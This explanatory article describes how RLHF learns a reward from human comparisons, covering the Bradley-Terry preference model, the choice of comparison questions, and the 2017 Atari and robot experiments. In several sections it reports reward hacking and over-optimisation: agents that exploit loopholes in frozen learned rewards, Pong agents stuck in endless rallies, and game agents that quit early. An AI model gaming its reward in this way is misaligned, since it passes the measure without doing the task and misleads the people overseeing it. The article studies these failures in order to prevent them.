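# Learning from side-by-side human comparisons: the standard method and its limits for robots and live interaction

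## Background: rewards, comparisons and resets

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a machine for a job when nobody can write down in code what counts as doing it well. People look at two samples of the machine's behaviour and say which is better. A statistical model fitted to many such choices then scores any new behaviour, and training pushes the machine towards high-scoring behaviour. The method is best known for its use in chatbots. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credit it with a decisive role in steering large language models towards what people want, and also list uses in image generation, games, simulated control and robotics.

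### A robot and a table

Suppose a robot arm has to clear a table. Many times a minute, it receives an observation, such as a camera image and the angles of its joints, and outputs an action, which is a small movement of the arm or gripper. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and it is now usually a neural network. A run, which papers call a trajectory or a rollout, is one complete attempt at the job, stored as a sequence of observations and actions. A segment is a short stretch of a run, often one or two seconds long.

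In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot also receives a reward after each action, a number that is high when things are going well. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy by trial and error to maximize the total reward over a run. This takes many runs, and each new one requires a reset, which means returning the environment to a chosen earlier state so that another attempt can begin there. In a simulator, this usually means loading a saved state. In a dining room, a person has to put the plates and cutlery back, and their positions will be slightly different each time.

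A video game's score can serve as the reward, but a task like cleaning a table has no score. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensors, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) saw no clear way to construct one. Later authors often cite their paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, as the start of the modern method.

A reward for clearing a table with a robot arm is hard to write by hand. If the arm earns one point for every object that leaves the tabletop, it can score well by sweeping everything onto the floor. A penalty for breakages requires a way to detect them, and the arm can avoid it by never touching the glasses. A single point at the end, when the table is bare and the dishes are in the sink, describes the goal correctly, but an untrained arm will almost never get there by moving at random, so the algorithm almost always receives a reward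 of zero.

Kaufmann and colleagues describe the same problem in general terms. A sparse signal of success gives an algorithm little to learn from, so designers add intermediate rewards, but these often reward behaviour that merely tends to accompany success. The result can be reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward through a loophole without doing the real task. Their examples include game-playing agents that collected intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, and others that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

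Instructions in ordinary language make a reward even harder to program. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) gives the example of a request to set a cup down near someone. A programmed reward would have to handle every wording of the request and every way of fulfilling it, ignore the colour of the cup, and define how close counts as "near".

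### Why ask for comparisons

A person could show the robot what to do. In imitation learning, the policy learns to copy a human demonstration; in inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm infers a reward that would explain the demonstration. These methods may work quite well for clearing a table, since a person can guide an arm by remote control. They work less well for a machine with many joints and a body unlike a human one, the case that concerned Christiano and colleagues. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) considers a still harder case, a swarm of robots. The goal is defined for the swarm as a whole, so nobody knows what reward each robot should get. The expert can hardly demonstrate the target behaviour either, but can still watch two attempts and rank them.

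Demonstrations have problems even where people can give them. Kaufmann and colleagues note that a demonstration generally does not pin down the reward behind it, that a system trained this way struggles to do better than its teacher, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. (Someone who carries six glasses at once may well prefer that the robot make two trips.)

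Judging how well a task is done takes less skill than doing it. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which people trained an agent by approving or disapproving of its actions as they watched, and the agent became better at the task than its trainers. The trainers gave direct feedback rather than comparisons, but the experiment supports a premise of both methods, that a teacher need not be good at the task.

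People could give an agent's behavior marks out of ten instead of comparing examples side by side. Volume is a problem for both methods, because training can take hundreds or thousands of hours of the agent's experience, which is too much for people to judge in full. The remedy for both is to fit a model to a small sample of judgments and use it to score the rest.

The reason to prefer comparisons is that people make them more consistently than they give scores. Someone might well give a run that leaves one glass behind and a puddle of wine on the cloth a six in the morning and a seven in the afternoon. It is easier to say consistently whether that run beats one that left three plates behind. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially for the movements of simulated robots. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019)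 reported the same difficulty with text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. In their early experiments, people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when asked for an absolute number.

This evidence is weaker than its influence would suggest. Both teams were reporting their working experience, and when Christiano and colleagues tested learning from scores against learning from comparisons, a program supplied the judgments instead of people. Comparisons are also limited because each one records only which run is better, not by how much, so the size of the gap has to be estimated from many judgments.

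### The method in four steps

The person who does the judging is the rater. With that word in place, the whole procedure is short.

1. The current policy produces two outputs. These may be two answers to the same question, or two segments of table-clearing.
2. A rater looks at both and says which is better.
3. A neural network, the preference model, learns from the accumulated choices to give any output a single number, so that the outputs raters preferred tend to get the higher numbers. Many papers call this network a reward model.
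4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy, with the preference model's number in the place where a hand-written reward would have gone. That number is the learned reward.

The cycle then usually repeats, because a better policy does things that no rater has yet seen. Christiano and colleagues ran all the steps at the same time. The agent kept practising while raters compared clips of its recent behaviour, and each new batch of choices updated the preference model. Raters could also call a pair equal or say that they could not compare it, and the pairs they could not compare were left out of the data.

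Most of the reduction in rater effort comes from step 3. Raters in those experiments gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the preference model scored all of them. The policy therefore learns from the raters only through the preference model, and it is trained on that model's errors too.

In step 1, the two attempts may begin from the same state or from wherever the agent happened to be, and this choice matters a good deal for robots. Attempts that begin from the same state, with the same plates in the same places, form a matched pair and differ only in what the agent did and in chance. The papers that developed the method do not all agree on this choice.

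### From handwriting samples to language models

Psychologists used comparisons for measurement long before robots were trained with them. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone wanted to place things like handwriting specimens and children's drawings on a scale of excellence, which can't be measured directly. A judge who sees the same pair twice may answer differently the second time, and Thurstone used this inconsistency to work out distances on the scale from many judgments of which specimen was better. The more consistently the judgments favour one specimen, the farther apart the two lie, and an even split puts them at the same point. Thurstone also remarked that a judge in a generous mood will see more merit in both specimens of a pair. This would distort marks given one at a time, but it should largely cancel out in a comparison.

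Machine learning adopted the comparison model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model gives each item one number, and the difference between two items' numbers determines the probability that a judge prefers one to the other. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traced his interest to taste tests, where no natural scale exists and tasters' senses tire if they consider many samples at once. He added that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo seems to have proposed the same model for chess in 1929.

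In an example from the 1952 paper, two tasters each compared roast pork from hogs on three different diets, five times for each pair of diets. One taster chose the first diet in one of its ten comparisons, and the other chose it in seven. The pooled verdicts showed no reliable difference between the diets, although the tasters plainly disagreed about them. Giving each item a single score averages over people who want different things, including when the items are robot runs or chatbot answers.

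According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups, one around Akrour and one around Weiwei Cheng, independently introduced comparisons into reinforcement learning in 2011. In the version of Akrour and colleagues, the robot demonstrates a new policy, the expert ranks it against the best one so far, and the algorithm updates its estimate of the expert's preferences before picking the next candidate. APRIL, the 2012 refinement, chose candidates that would make each ranking more informative. A couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on two standard test problems, both small by present standards: getting a car up a hill and planning a course of cancer treatment.

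Akrour's expert ranked whole runs. Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* proposed comparing two short runs instead, on the grounds that people can take in short demonstrations more easily. Both runs had to start from the same state. In three of the four test problems, a run lasted ten time steps. In the fourth, riding a bicycle, it lasted three hundred, or a few seconds of riding.

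To produce these pairs, Wilson and colleagues assumed a simulator that could run any policy from any starting state. They could also choose the starting states, for instance to exclude those in which the bicycle had already crashed. In the experiments, a program that knew the desired policy answered the questions instead of a person, so the results show that the mathematics works but not how well a human rater would have done.

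Christiano and colleagues adopted this form of question in 2017, asking human contractors to compare one- to two-second clips of Atari games and simulated robots. The policies were deep neural networks, far larger than anything in the earlier work. The researchers did not assume that they could reset the system to an arbitrary state, so the two clips in a pair generally no longer began in the same situation. They acknowledged that this makes a comparison harder to interpret, but reported that the method still worked on their tasks, where both clips always showed the same game or the same simulated body.

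Language models followed in 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Raters read the opening of a text and picked the best of four possible continuations. The team offered four so that raters could compare several candidates after reading the opening once. Florian Böhm and colleagues were doing something similar for news summaries at the same time. The name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" came into use in papers from 2021 and 2022, and many people now know the method only as it applies to text.

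In that form, the outputs again had a common starting point without anyone arranging it, since all four continuations follow the same opening. After the table-clearing robot's first attempt, the plates are in the sink and there may be gravy on the rug, so a second attempt would start from a different state. The Interactive Agents Team, whose agents carried out people's requests in a simulated house, considered having people go through the same interaction twice from controlled conditions. They judged this hard to do in robotics, and expected long interactions to diverge even from a shared start. What happens to the method when the second output can't start from the same point as the first?

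## Collecting comparisons and fitting the preference model

Two clips from an Atari game could begin in different situations, for instance with more lives left or at a later level. Christiano and colleagues told raters to ignore how the agent had got there and to judge only what happened in the clip. The paper prints these instructions in full, along with the formula and most of the settings, which makes the 2017 protocol a good one to follow from start to finish.

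### From clips to recorded answers

At first the untrained policy acted more or less at random. The researchers cut its runs into clips, 1.5 seconds long for the simulated robots and 1.7 seconds for the games, and sent pairs of clips to raters. For the robots, a quarter of all comparisons came from this first stage. The researchers then asked for comparisons less often as the agent trained, with the rate scheduled to reach half its initial value after two million frames. This left some comparisons for the new behaviour that appeared as the policy improved.

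Most raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They read one or two sentences about the task, and those assigned to a game first played it for five minutes, since a short clip often doesn't reveal what a game is about. They then had to pick the clip "in which better things happen". Each answer took three to five seconds on average. Each task needed several hundred to several thousand answers, which took between half an hour and five hours.

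The instructions for each task could be quite specific. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, raters judged first whether its centre moved to the right, and used height to break ties. For a pendulum, they chose the clip in which it pointed roughly upwards. People in these experiments were therefore applying a rule that the researchers had written in English. That suits a benchmark with a known score, where the team can check the result. It tests whether people can convey a goal they have been given, but not whether they would agree on one.

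Raters can also judge only what the video shows. The standard robot tasks subtract points for large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. Raters can't see torque on screen, so the researchers removed that penalty. Similarly, a rater watching a real arm clear a table couldn't see how hard it gripped a wine glass.

The database stores each answer as a pair of weights. "Left" puts a weight of 1 on the left clip and 0 on the right one, "right" does the reverse, and "tie" puts a half on each. The remaining option, "can't tell", discards the pair. Raters for the games were instructed to use it sparingly, which seems wise, because the discarded pairs come from moments that people find confusing, and the preference model still has to score those moments without any answers about them.

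### From answers to scores

The preference model takes in what the agent observed and did at one time step (for the games, the last four frames) and outputs a number. A clip's score is the sum of these numbers. Raters don't mark which moments they liked, so the model can learn to tell good moments from bad ones only because similar moments appear in many clips, some of which won their comparisons and some of which lost. Summing also assumes that the timing of events within a clip doesn't matter. It doesn't fit raters who judge a clip by its worst moment or its ending.

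The next step is to relate scores to choices. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out the assumptions under which the usual formula holds. Every output has a true score. A rater perceives each score with some personal error and picks the output whose perceived score is higher. Let clip A have score *a* and clip B have score *b*. The rater picks A whenever the errors favour B by less than *a* − *b*. If the difference between the two errors follows the standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one, the probability of picking A is the Bradley-Terry formula:

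```
P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(a - b)))
                    = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))
```

Normally distributed errors would give Thurstone's model instead. Its curve has a similar shape but is less convenient to compute.

Suppose two clips of the table-clearing robot have summed scores of 2.0 and 0.8. The difference is 1.2, so the predicted probability that a rater will choose the first clip is 1/(1 + exp(−1.2)), or about 0.77.

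To allow for carelessness, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater picks between the two clips uniformly at random, which changes the prediction from 0.77 to 0.9 × 0.77 + 0.05, or 0.74. The adjustment is small here but matters more for lopsided pairs. The plain formula approaches certainty as the gap grows, but people still make occasional mistakes even when the answer is obvious. The adjusted prediction never rises above 0.95.

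Fitting the model means finding the network weights that make the recorded answers as probable as possible. If the answers are independent, their joint probability is a product. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. The result is the cross-entropy loss:

```
loss = - sum over all pairs of
       [ weight on A × ln P(A preferred to B)
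       + weight on B × ln P(B preferred to A) ]
```

This example ignores the 10% adjustment. The pair adds −ln 0.77, or about 0.26, to the loss if the rater picks the first clip, as predicted, and −ln 0.23, or about 1.5, if the rater picks the second. The correction to the scores is proportional to the gap between the prediction and the answer, which is 0.23 for the expected choice and 0.77 for the surprising one. The table below shows a single correction applied directly to the two scores, with a step size of 0.5.

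| Rater's answer | First clip's score | Second clip's score | New probability for the first clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clip | 2.12 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Tie | 1.87 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Second clip | 1.62 | 1.18 | 0.61 |

A surprising answer moves the scores more than three times as far as an expected one, and a tie moves them closer together. In practice, the correction changes the network's weights, so the scores of similar clips also change.

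The allowance for random answers limits how far a very surprising answer can move the scores. Suppose the gap were 6 instead of 1.2 and the rater still chose the worse clip. The plain formula gives that choice a probability of about 1 in 400, so the correction is nearly 1.0, the maximum. With the allowance, the correction is only about 0.04, because a random answer is now a much more likely explanation than a badly wrong score.

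Bradley and Terry gave each item its own score, whereas a preference model uses a network to compute scores. Sun and colleagues contrast two uses of the formula. A public leaderboard of chatbots ranked 130 models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model appeared in over 26,000 on average and its score was easy to estimate. In the data for a preference model, a given output typically appears in one comparison, which is far too few to estimate its score separately, and outputs that nobody has compared would have no score at all. A network can score these outputs because it computes the score from an output's features, so evidence about one output informs the scores of similar ones. Sun and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, including a smooth true reward and enough comparisons, the differences between the fitted scores converge on the true differences.

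### Why the scores have no zero

The formula depends only on the difference *a* − *b*. If both clips scored 100 points more, at 102.0 and 100.8, the probability would still be 0.77 and every correction would be the same. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the overall level of the scores, however many are collected, and a clip's score alone does not show whether the clip was good or bad. Adding a constant at every time step also changes nothing if the two clips are equally long, as they were in the 2017 experiments. If one clip had 20 steps and the other 30, the constant would not cancel, and the longer clip would gain or lose points relative to the shorter one just because of its length.

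Multiplying the scores, by contrast, changes the probabilities. Doubling them turns a gap of 1.2 into 2.4 and raises the probability from 0.77 to 0.92. The comparisons therefore determine the size of the gaps, but only relative to how inconsistent the raters are. Careful raters' answers fit larger gaps than erratic raters' answers do, even if both groups want the same thing from the robot.

The learned reward's level and unit have little to do with the task, so Christiano and colleagues normalised the reward before passing it to the agent. They gave it an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for the games. They could equally well have changed the learning rate and other training settings to match. Their preference model was an ensemble, a set of three networks fitted to the answers. Each network could settle at its own level and scale, so they normalised the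 networks' outputs separately before averaging them.

### Held-out answers and rater error

Each network in the ensemble trained on its own random sample of comparisons, drawn with repeats allowed and equal in size to the whole database. Such a sample misses about 37% of the database (a fraction 1/*e*), and each network had a held-out set of that size for testing. The loss is normally somewhat higher on held-out comparisons than on training comparisons, but a large difference means that the network has memorised answers. The researchers adjusted a penalty on large weights to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

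This test measures how well the model predicts raters' answers, and raters make mistakes. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) had ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning compare clips of Hopper, a task with a known true reward, under nearly the same instructions as in 2017. In ordinary side-by-side comparison, 12.8% of their preferences contradicted the true reward. A model that had learned the true reward perfectly would therefore fail to predict about one in eight held-out answers from these raters. The assumption that 10% of answers are random explains only about 5 percentage points of that error, since half of random answers are right by chance. Most of the remaining errors presumably come from pairs of clips with nearly equal reward, where the Bradley-Terry curve already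 predicts mistakes.

Error against a known reward differs from disagreement between raters, since two people can make the same mistake, or give different answers because they want different things. In most of the Atari games, human answers worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of answers from a program that knew the score. They often worked about as well as 40% fewer of the program's answers. Christiano and colleagues listed human error, inconsistency between contractors, and the uneven pace at which the contractors worked as possible reasons for the gap, but did not measure how much each contributed.

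The formula can account for some raters being more careful than others. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a version that multiplies the gap *a* − *b* by a reliability coefficient for each rater. The example pair gives 0.92 with a coefficient of 2 and 0.65 with a coefficient of one half. The fit then gives less weight to surprising answers from unreliable raters. But the method assumes that all raters share the same preferences and differ only in care, so someone who consistently wants the glasses cleared before the plates would look unreliable.

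Some inconsistency in raters' answers is useful because the fit uses it, as Thurstone did, to estimate how far apart two options are. A rater who never erred would give the same answers whether the gap was tiny or enormous.

### What one answer can tell, and which pairs to ask about

An answer of "left" or "right" carries at most one bit of information. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, make this point in arguing for comments in ordinary language, such as a request to move faster, which at least name what was wrong. One bit is also the ideal case, in which both answers were equally likely beforehand and the rater makes no mistakes. If 10% of answers are random, the ceiling falls to about 0.7 bits. (A "tie" button raises the theoretical limit to about 1.6 bits, though only if raters use all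 three answers equally often.)

Human time already cost more than computing in 2017. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers for an Atari game took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. This is a good reason to choose the questions carefully.

A rater's answer can be hard to predict and still provide little information. Suppose the three networks in the ensemble each predict the probability that a rater will prefer the left clip. For one pair of clips, all three predictions are 0.5. For another, they are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The average is 0.5 both times. But in the first case, all three networks predict that the clips are about equally good, so the rater will choose more or less at random and the answer will provide very little information. In the second case, the predictions conflict, so either answer will be evidence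 against at least one of the networks.

Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept those with the highest variance between the three predictions. This rule would select the second pair. Some later methods would select the first, because they rank pairs by average entropy, which is highest when each network's prediction is close to 50:50. Kaufmann and colleagues criticise ranking by entropy because it favours the questions whose answers should be most random, which are also the hardest for people to answer. Hirota and colleagues also note that people struggle to choose consistently between two nearly equal runs.

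Very easy questions also cause problems. Early in training, most clips of a robot learning to walk show it falling over. Kompatscher and colleagues point out that if raters only ever prefer standing to lying on the ground, the robot will learn to stand still. Raters also need to compare crawling forward with lying still. Another problem is that when one side practically always wins, the answers fit a score gap of 6 about as well as a gap of 60, so Sun and colleagues advise comparing outputs with fairly similar scores. The best questions are probably about pairs that a person can tell apart but the current model cannot.

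One criterion that comes close to this is information gain, the amount by which an answer should reduce uncertainty about the reward. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, it tends to produce questions that are easier for people to answer, because an answer conveys more when the rater is sure of it. Other methods favour recent clips, so that raters don't judge situations the agent no longer visits, or choose a varied batch, so that raters don't get the same question repeatedly. When a rater is waiting, it may be better to ask a decent question immediately than to take a minute to find the ideal one.

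Choosing pairs selectively improves results less reliably than the theory suggests. Kaufmann and colleagues report that selecting pairs by uncertainty often does better than choosing them at random, but random choice has been competitive in some experiments. In experiments from 2017, choosing pairs by disagreement made the results worse on some tasks. For a new robot task, random pairs seem a reasonable place to start.

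### Longer clips, rankings and groups

Another way to learn more from each answer is to show longer clips. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what they were looking at. With longer ones, the time per answer grew in proportion to clip length, and the researchers aimed for the shortest clips for which this was true. They still suspected that short clips had confused raters of the game Q\*bert. A clip of a second and a half might show a robot's gripper closing on a glass but not whether the glass reaches the sink.

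Ranking gets more pairs from the same number of answers. If a rater prefers A to B and B to C, they should also prefer A to C, so nobody needs to ask. *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Hwang, Lee and colleagues, uses this inference in a method called SeqRank. In its better version, the rater compares each new clip with the best one so far. If the new clip loses, the answer yields one pair. If it wins, it must also be better than every earlier clip, so a win for the tenth clip would yield nine pairs. In a random order, the *n*th clip is the best so far with probability 1/*n*, so its comparison yields an average of 2(*n* − 1)/*n* pairs, which approaches two as *n* grows. A simpler version, which compares each clip with the one just before it, averages 1.39 pairs per answer.

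The derived pairs provide more training data, but they add no information beyond what the rater's answers already imply. If the rater picks a mediocre tenth clip by mistake, the database may gain up to nine wrong pairs, and that clip becomes the standard for the next comparison. SeqRank assumes that preferences are transitive and that ties never occur, and its main experiments used a program as the rater, which always picks the clip with the higher true reward. In those conditions, the better version of SeqRank improved reward by 29% on walking and running tasks and success rate by 25% on manipulation tasks, compared with ordinary pairs.

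There is less evidence from people, but it also favours the method. Hwang and colleagues recruited 35 participants, only five of whom trained a policy from scratch, with 200 answers. The reward after that training was 47.7% higher than with ordinary pairs. Participants rated their satisfaction with the method 3.93 out of 5, against 2.20 for ordinary pairs. They said it was convenient to compare each clip with their favourite, which is plausible because only one clip was unfamiliar each time. On a real robot arm placing a block, the success rate after 800 answers was 50.5%, against 34.4% with ordinary pairs.

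Kompatscher and colleagues had people compare whole groups of clips. Their interface arranges up to about 200 clips in a circular chart, with similar behaviour side by side. The rater picks two groups, removes any clips that don't belong, and says which group is better. The software turns this judgment into as many pairs as there are clips in the larger group. The team also tried pairing every clip in one group with every clip in the other, but policies trained on that data often stopped improving at a mediocre level.

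In the same 21 minutes, the ten experts produced 86.7% more preferences with this interface than with ordinary pairs. Of these preferences, 10.8% contradicted the true reward, compared with 12.8% for ordinary pairs. The 86.7% increase counts derived pairs, so it does not mean that people made 86.7% more judgments. Participants found the interface more efficient but harder to use and more mentally demanding. The trained policies scored 1,043 on average, compared with 648 for ordinary pairs, but with ten participants the difference was not statistically significant.

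A simulation in the same paper compared groups with ordinary pairs, holding the number of preferences equal. Groups that an algorithm selected led to worse policies than ordinary pairs. Groups that covered the range from bad to good behaviour, which is how the researchers modelled a person exploring the chart, did somewhat better than ordinary pairs, though again not significantly. These results suggest that a derived pair is worth less than one a rater has actually looked at, and that groups help because they yield more preferences and let people choose what to compare.

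### Is the Bradley-Terry assumption needed?

The formula became standard without much testing of its assumptions about human error. Sun and colleagues note earlier objections, including that a single score per output cannot represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. They instead ask whether the formula is necessary even when preferences are consistent. To pick the best of several chatbot answers, a score only has to rank them correctly, and the exact probabilities don't matter.

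They therefore tried a cruder method, labelling each output a winner or a loser regardless of which output it had competed against, and training an ordinary classifier to tell winners from losers. The classifier's confidence that an output was a winner served as the score. They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, with six language models and two datasets, using each learned score to pick the best of 500 candidate answers. The classifiers did better overall, and their performance fell less as the share of wrong labels rose. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The Hopper experts' 12.8% error rate is above that threshold and would favour the classifier, although a threshold from chatbot data may not apply to robots.

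An existing reward model, rather than people, supplied the preferences in these tests. The researchers added errors at rates from 5% to 38%, a range they considered realistic for human labelling. They generated the errors from a logistic curve, so the Bradley-Terry assumption about noise held in every run, yet the simpler method still usually performed better. The tests therefore compare how well each method handles noisy data, but they don't measure how the Bradley-Terry formula performs when real raters depart from it.

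The argument that only order matters is also weaker for a robot, because its learning algorithm adds up rewards over a run. Suppose one run has two segments worth 3 and 0, and another has two segments worth 2 each. The second run has the higher total, 4 to 3. Squaring the scores keeps the segments in the same order, but the first run now has the higher total, 9 to 8.

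## Training the agent on the learned reward

Once it has a preference model, the table-clearing robot can practise much as it would with a hand-written reward. The learned reward keeps changing, though, because raters continue answering questions while the robot practises.

### Acting, comparing and refitting at the same time

Christiano and colleagues trained the agent, collected the raters' comparisons and refitted the preference model in three separate processes. None of these waits for the others, so the agent may train for a while on a slightly outdated reward.

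Wang, Liu and Jin's *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* describes serious drawbacks of two simpler schedules. If raters judged every sample, their workload would grow with the agent's experience, and training would stop at each step to wait for them. Learning the whole reward before training the agent is also difficult, because raters can only judge behaviour that has already been produced. Unless a good dataset already exists, finding informative behaviour is an exploration problem at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself. For example, a robot arm that moves at random will almost never put a glass in the sink, so raters will have almost no chance to say that they like it.

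Wang and colleagues propose keeping a set of reward functions that fit the answers so far, and asking a rater about a new run only when those functions disagree about it. They prove that the number of questions depends on how complicated the reward is, not on how much practice the agent needs. The proof assumes a known formula for how raters choose, such as Bradley-Terry.

A changing reward can also mislead the agent early on. Christiano and colleagues used policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly and had worked with changing rewards before. For the robots, they tuned a bonus for varied actions so that the agent would keep exploring as the reward shifted. For the games, they fitted the preference model to the first 500 answers before the agent began learning, since rewards from an untrained model might have led to bad behaviour that the agent could not unlearn.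 They also kept only the latest 3,000 answers, to give those about new behaviour enough weight.

### The 2017 results

The experiments used tasks with a known reward, which the researchers hid from the agent. Many simulated robot tasks end the run when the robot falls over, and the agent could learn from this that falling is bad, so the researchers removed such endings. They also blacked out the score on the Atari screens.

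The team trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks, using 700 human answers for each agent. For comparison, they trained other agents on the true reward, or on 350, 700 or 1,400 answers that a program generated from the true reward. With 700 answers, the method nearly matched training on the true reward on all eight tasks, though progress was less steady. With 1,400 of the program's answers, it did slightly better than training on the true reward. The researchers suspected that the learned reward gave points to behaviour that usually comes before success, which gives an agent more guidance.

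Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, depending on the task. The exception was Ant, a walking robot, where people did significantly better than the program. They had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this instruction helped more than the hand-written bonus for staying upright in the task's own reward.

The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human answers each. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 answers from the program were enough to match or come close to training on the true score. In Seaquest and Q\*bert, agents trained on the program's answers learned more slowly but eventually reached nearly the same level. Agents for Space Invaders and Breakout improved a lot but never matched training on the true score. With human answers, the Q\*bert agent failed to beat the first level.

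In Enduro, a driving game, the agent trained by raters, by contrast, beat the one trained on the true score with the same type of algorithm. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so the true score gives it little to learn from. Raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking.

The researchers then taught three behaviours for which no reward existed, answering the comparison questions themselves. The one-legged Hopper learned to do backflips repeatedly and land upright from 900 answers, and a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800. Each took under an hour. An agent playing Enduro learned from about 1,300 answers to keep its car level with other cars for much of the time, although changes in the background disrupted this.

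These results showed that the method could work with modern neural networks and a few hours of human time. They are weaker evidence of how people compare with a program on any particular task, because each human result came from a single training run, while the other curves averaged three or five runs. One of the researchers also supplied the human answers for two of the robot tasks.

Human hints do not always help, either. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), agents first imitated an expert player and then learned from comparisons. Agents trained on human answers did better than those trained on a program's answers in only one of nine games, and clearly worse in three. Raters preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but this created "reward pits", places where the agent kept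 repeating fruitless behaviour to collect more reward.

### Removing parts of the method

Christiano and colleagues also tested simpler versions of their method, with the program supplying the answers. In the most revealing test, they collected all the comparisons at the start. The preference model then captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part could produce bizarre behaviour. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and rallies repeated the same sequence of shots forever.

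An untrained Pong player misses most balls, so early clips presumably show raters much more about losing points than winning them. A preference model fitted to those clips could accurately predict held-out answers from the same stage, yet provide no useful reward for a player that never misses.

On the robot tasks, the researchers also tried comparing single frames instead of clips. They would have needed significantly more comparisons to reach the same results. A still image of the table-clearing robot holding a glass over the edge doesn't show whether it is picking the glass up or dropping it.

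In the last test, the program gave each clip's exact total reward instead of saying which clip was better. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied widely and made exact totals hard to predict. In Atari, the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, which avoided this problem, and comparisons worked better in some games but worse in others. Comparisons are therefore useful on these tasks partly because people compare clips more consistently than they score them, and partly because comparisons are less affected by the scale of the reward, though this second advantage can disappear, as in Atari.

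### How an agent exploits a learned reward

The Pong rallies are an example of over-optimisation, in which further training raises the learned reward but makes the behaviour worse. Over-optimisation can be detected when fresh human judgements of the behaviour get worse while the learned reward keeps rising. The learned reward alone isn't enough to detect it, because it also rises when the behaviour improves.

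Selecting behaviour by its learned score is enough to cause some exploitation of the reward model's errors. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) consider a learned score that equals the true score plus an independent error. Choosing the highest learned scores favours good behaviour, but also behaviour that the reward model overrates. If true scores and errors follow normal distributions with equal spread, only half of the apparent improvement is real on average.

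But under those assumptions the true score would still rise, only more slowly than the learned one. It would fall only if something else went wrong, such as errors growing as the agent moves into situations that raters haven't judged. For example, a robot trained on clips of careful table-clearing might try balancing a plate on a lamp and receive a very high score from the preference model.

Ibarz and colleagues showed that agents can exploit a learned reward that is no longer updated. They took preference models from successful training runs, stopped updating them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. In none of the nine games did the new agents do significantly better than the originals. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse because they found loopholes in the learned reward, which rose sharply during training while the game score collapsed.

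The original agents probably found some of the same loopholes, but raters were still answering questions while they trained. Once an exploit became common in the agent's play, it also appeared in the clips, and raters marked it down. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they froze the feedback. With continuing feedback, they saw some temporary drops in performance, especially when the answers contained many errors. These results are the best argument for keeping raters involved throughout training, though a real robot would have to carry out the exploit before anyone could correct it.

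### Can a learned reward train a fresh agent?

If the original agent works and nobody plans to change it, a flawed reward may not matter, and the developers can discard it. But they need a sound reward to train a different network or use a better learning algorithm later. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers should test the reward directly by freezing it, training a new agent on it from scratch, and measuring that agent's true performance.

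The experiment used Half-Cheetah, with a program giving noisy answers to the comparisons. The researchers varied how long the original agent practised between rounds of comparisons, so that its total practice ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps, but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each reward. With more practice, the original agents performed better, but new agents trained on the resulting rewards performed worse.

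The likely explanation is that an agent that improves quickly soon produces mostly good behaviour, so the compared clips contain little information about bad behaviour or how to get from bad to good. The original agent no longer needs that information, but a new agent does because it starts out behaving badly. For example, a preference model fitted mostly to clips of a nearly clear table might be a very poor guide for a new agent facing a full one.

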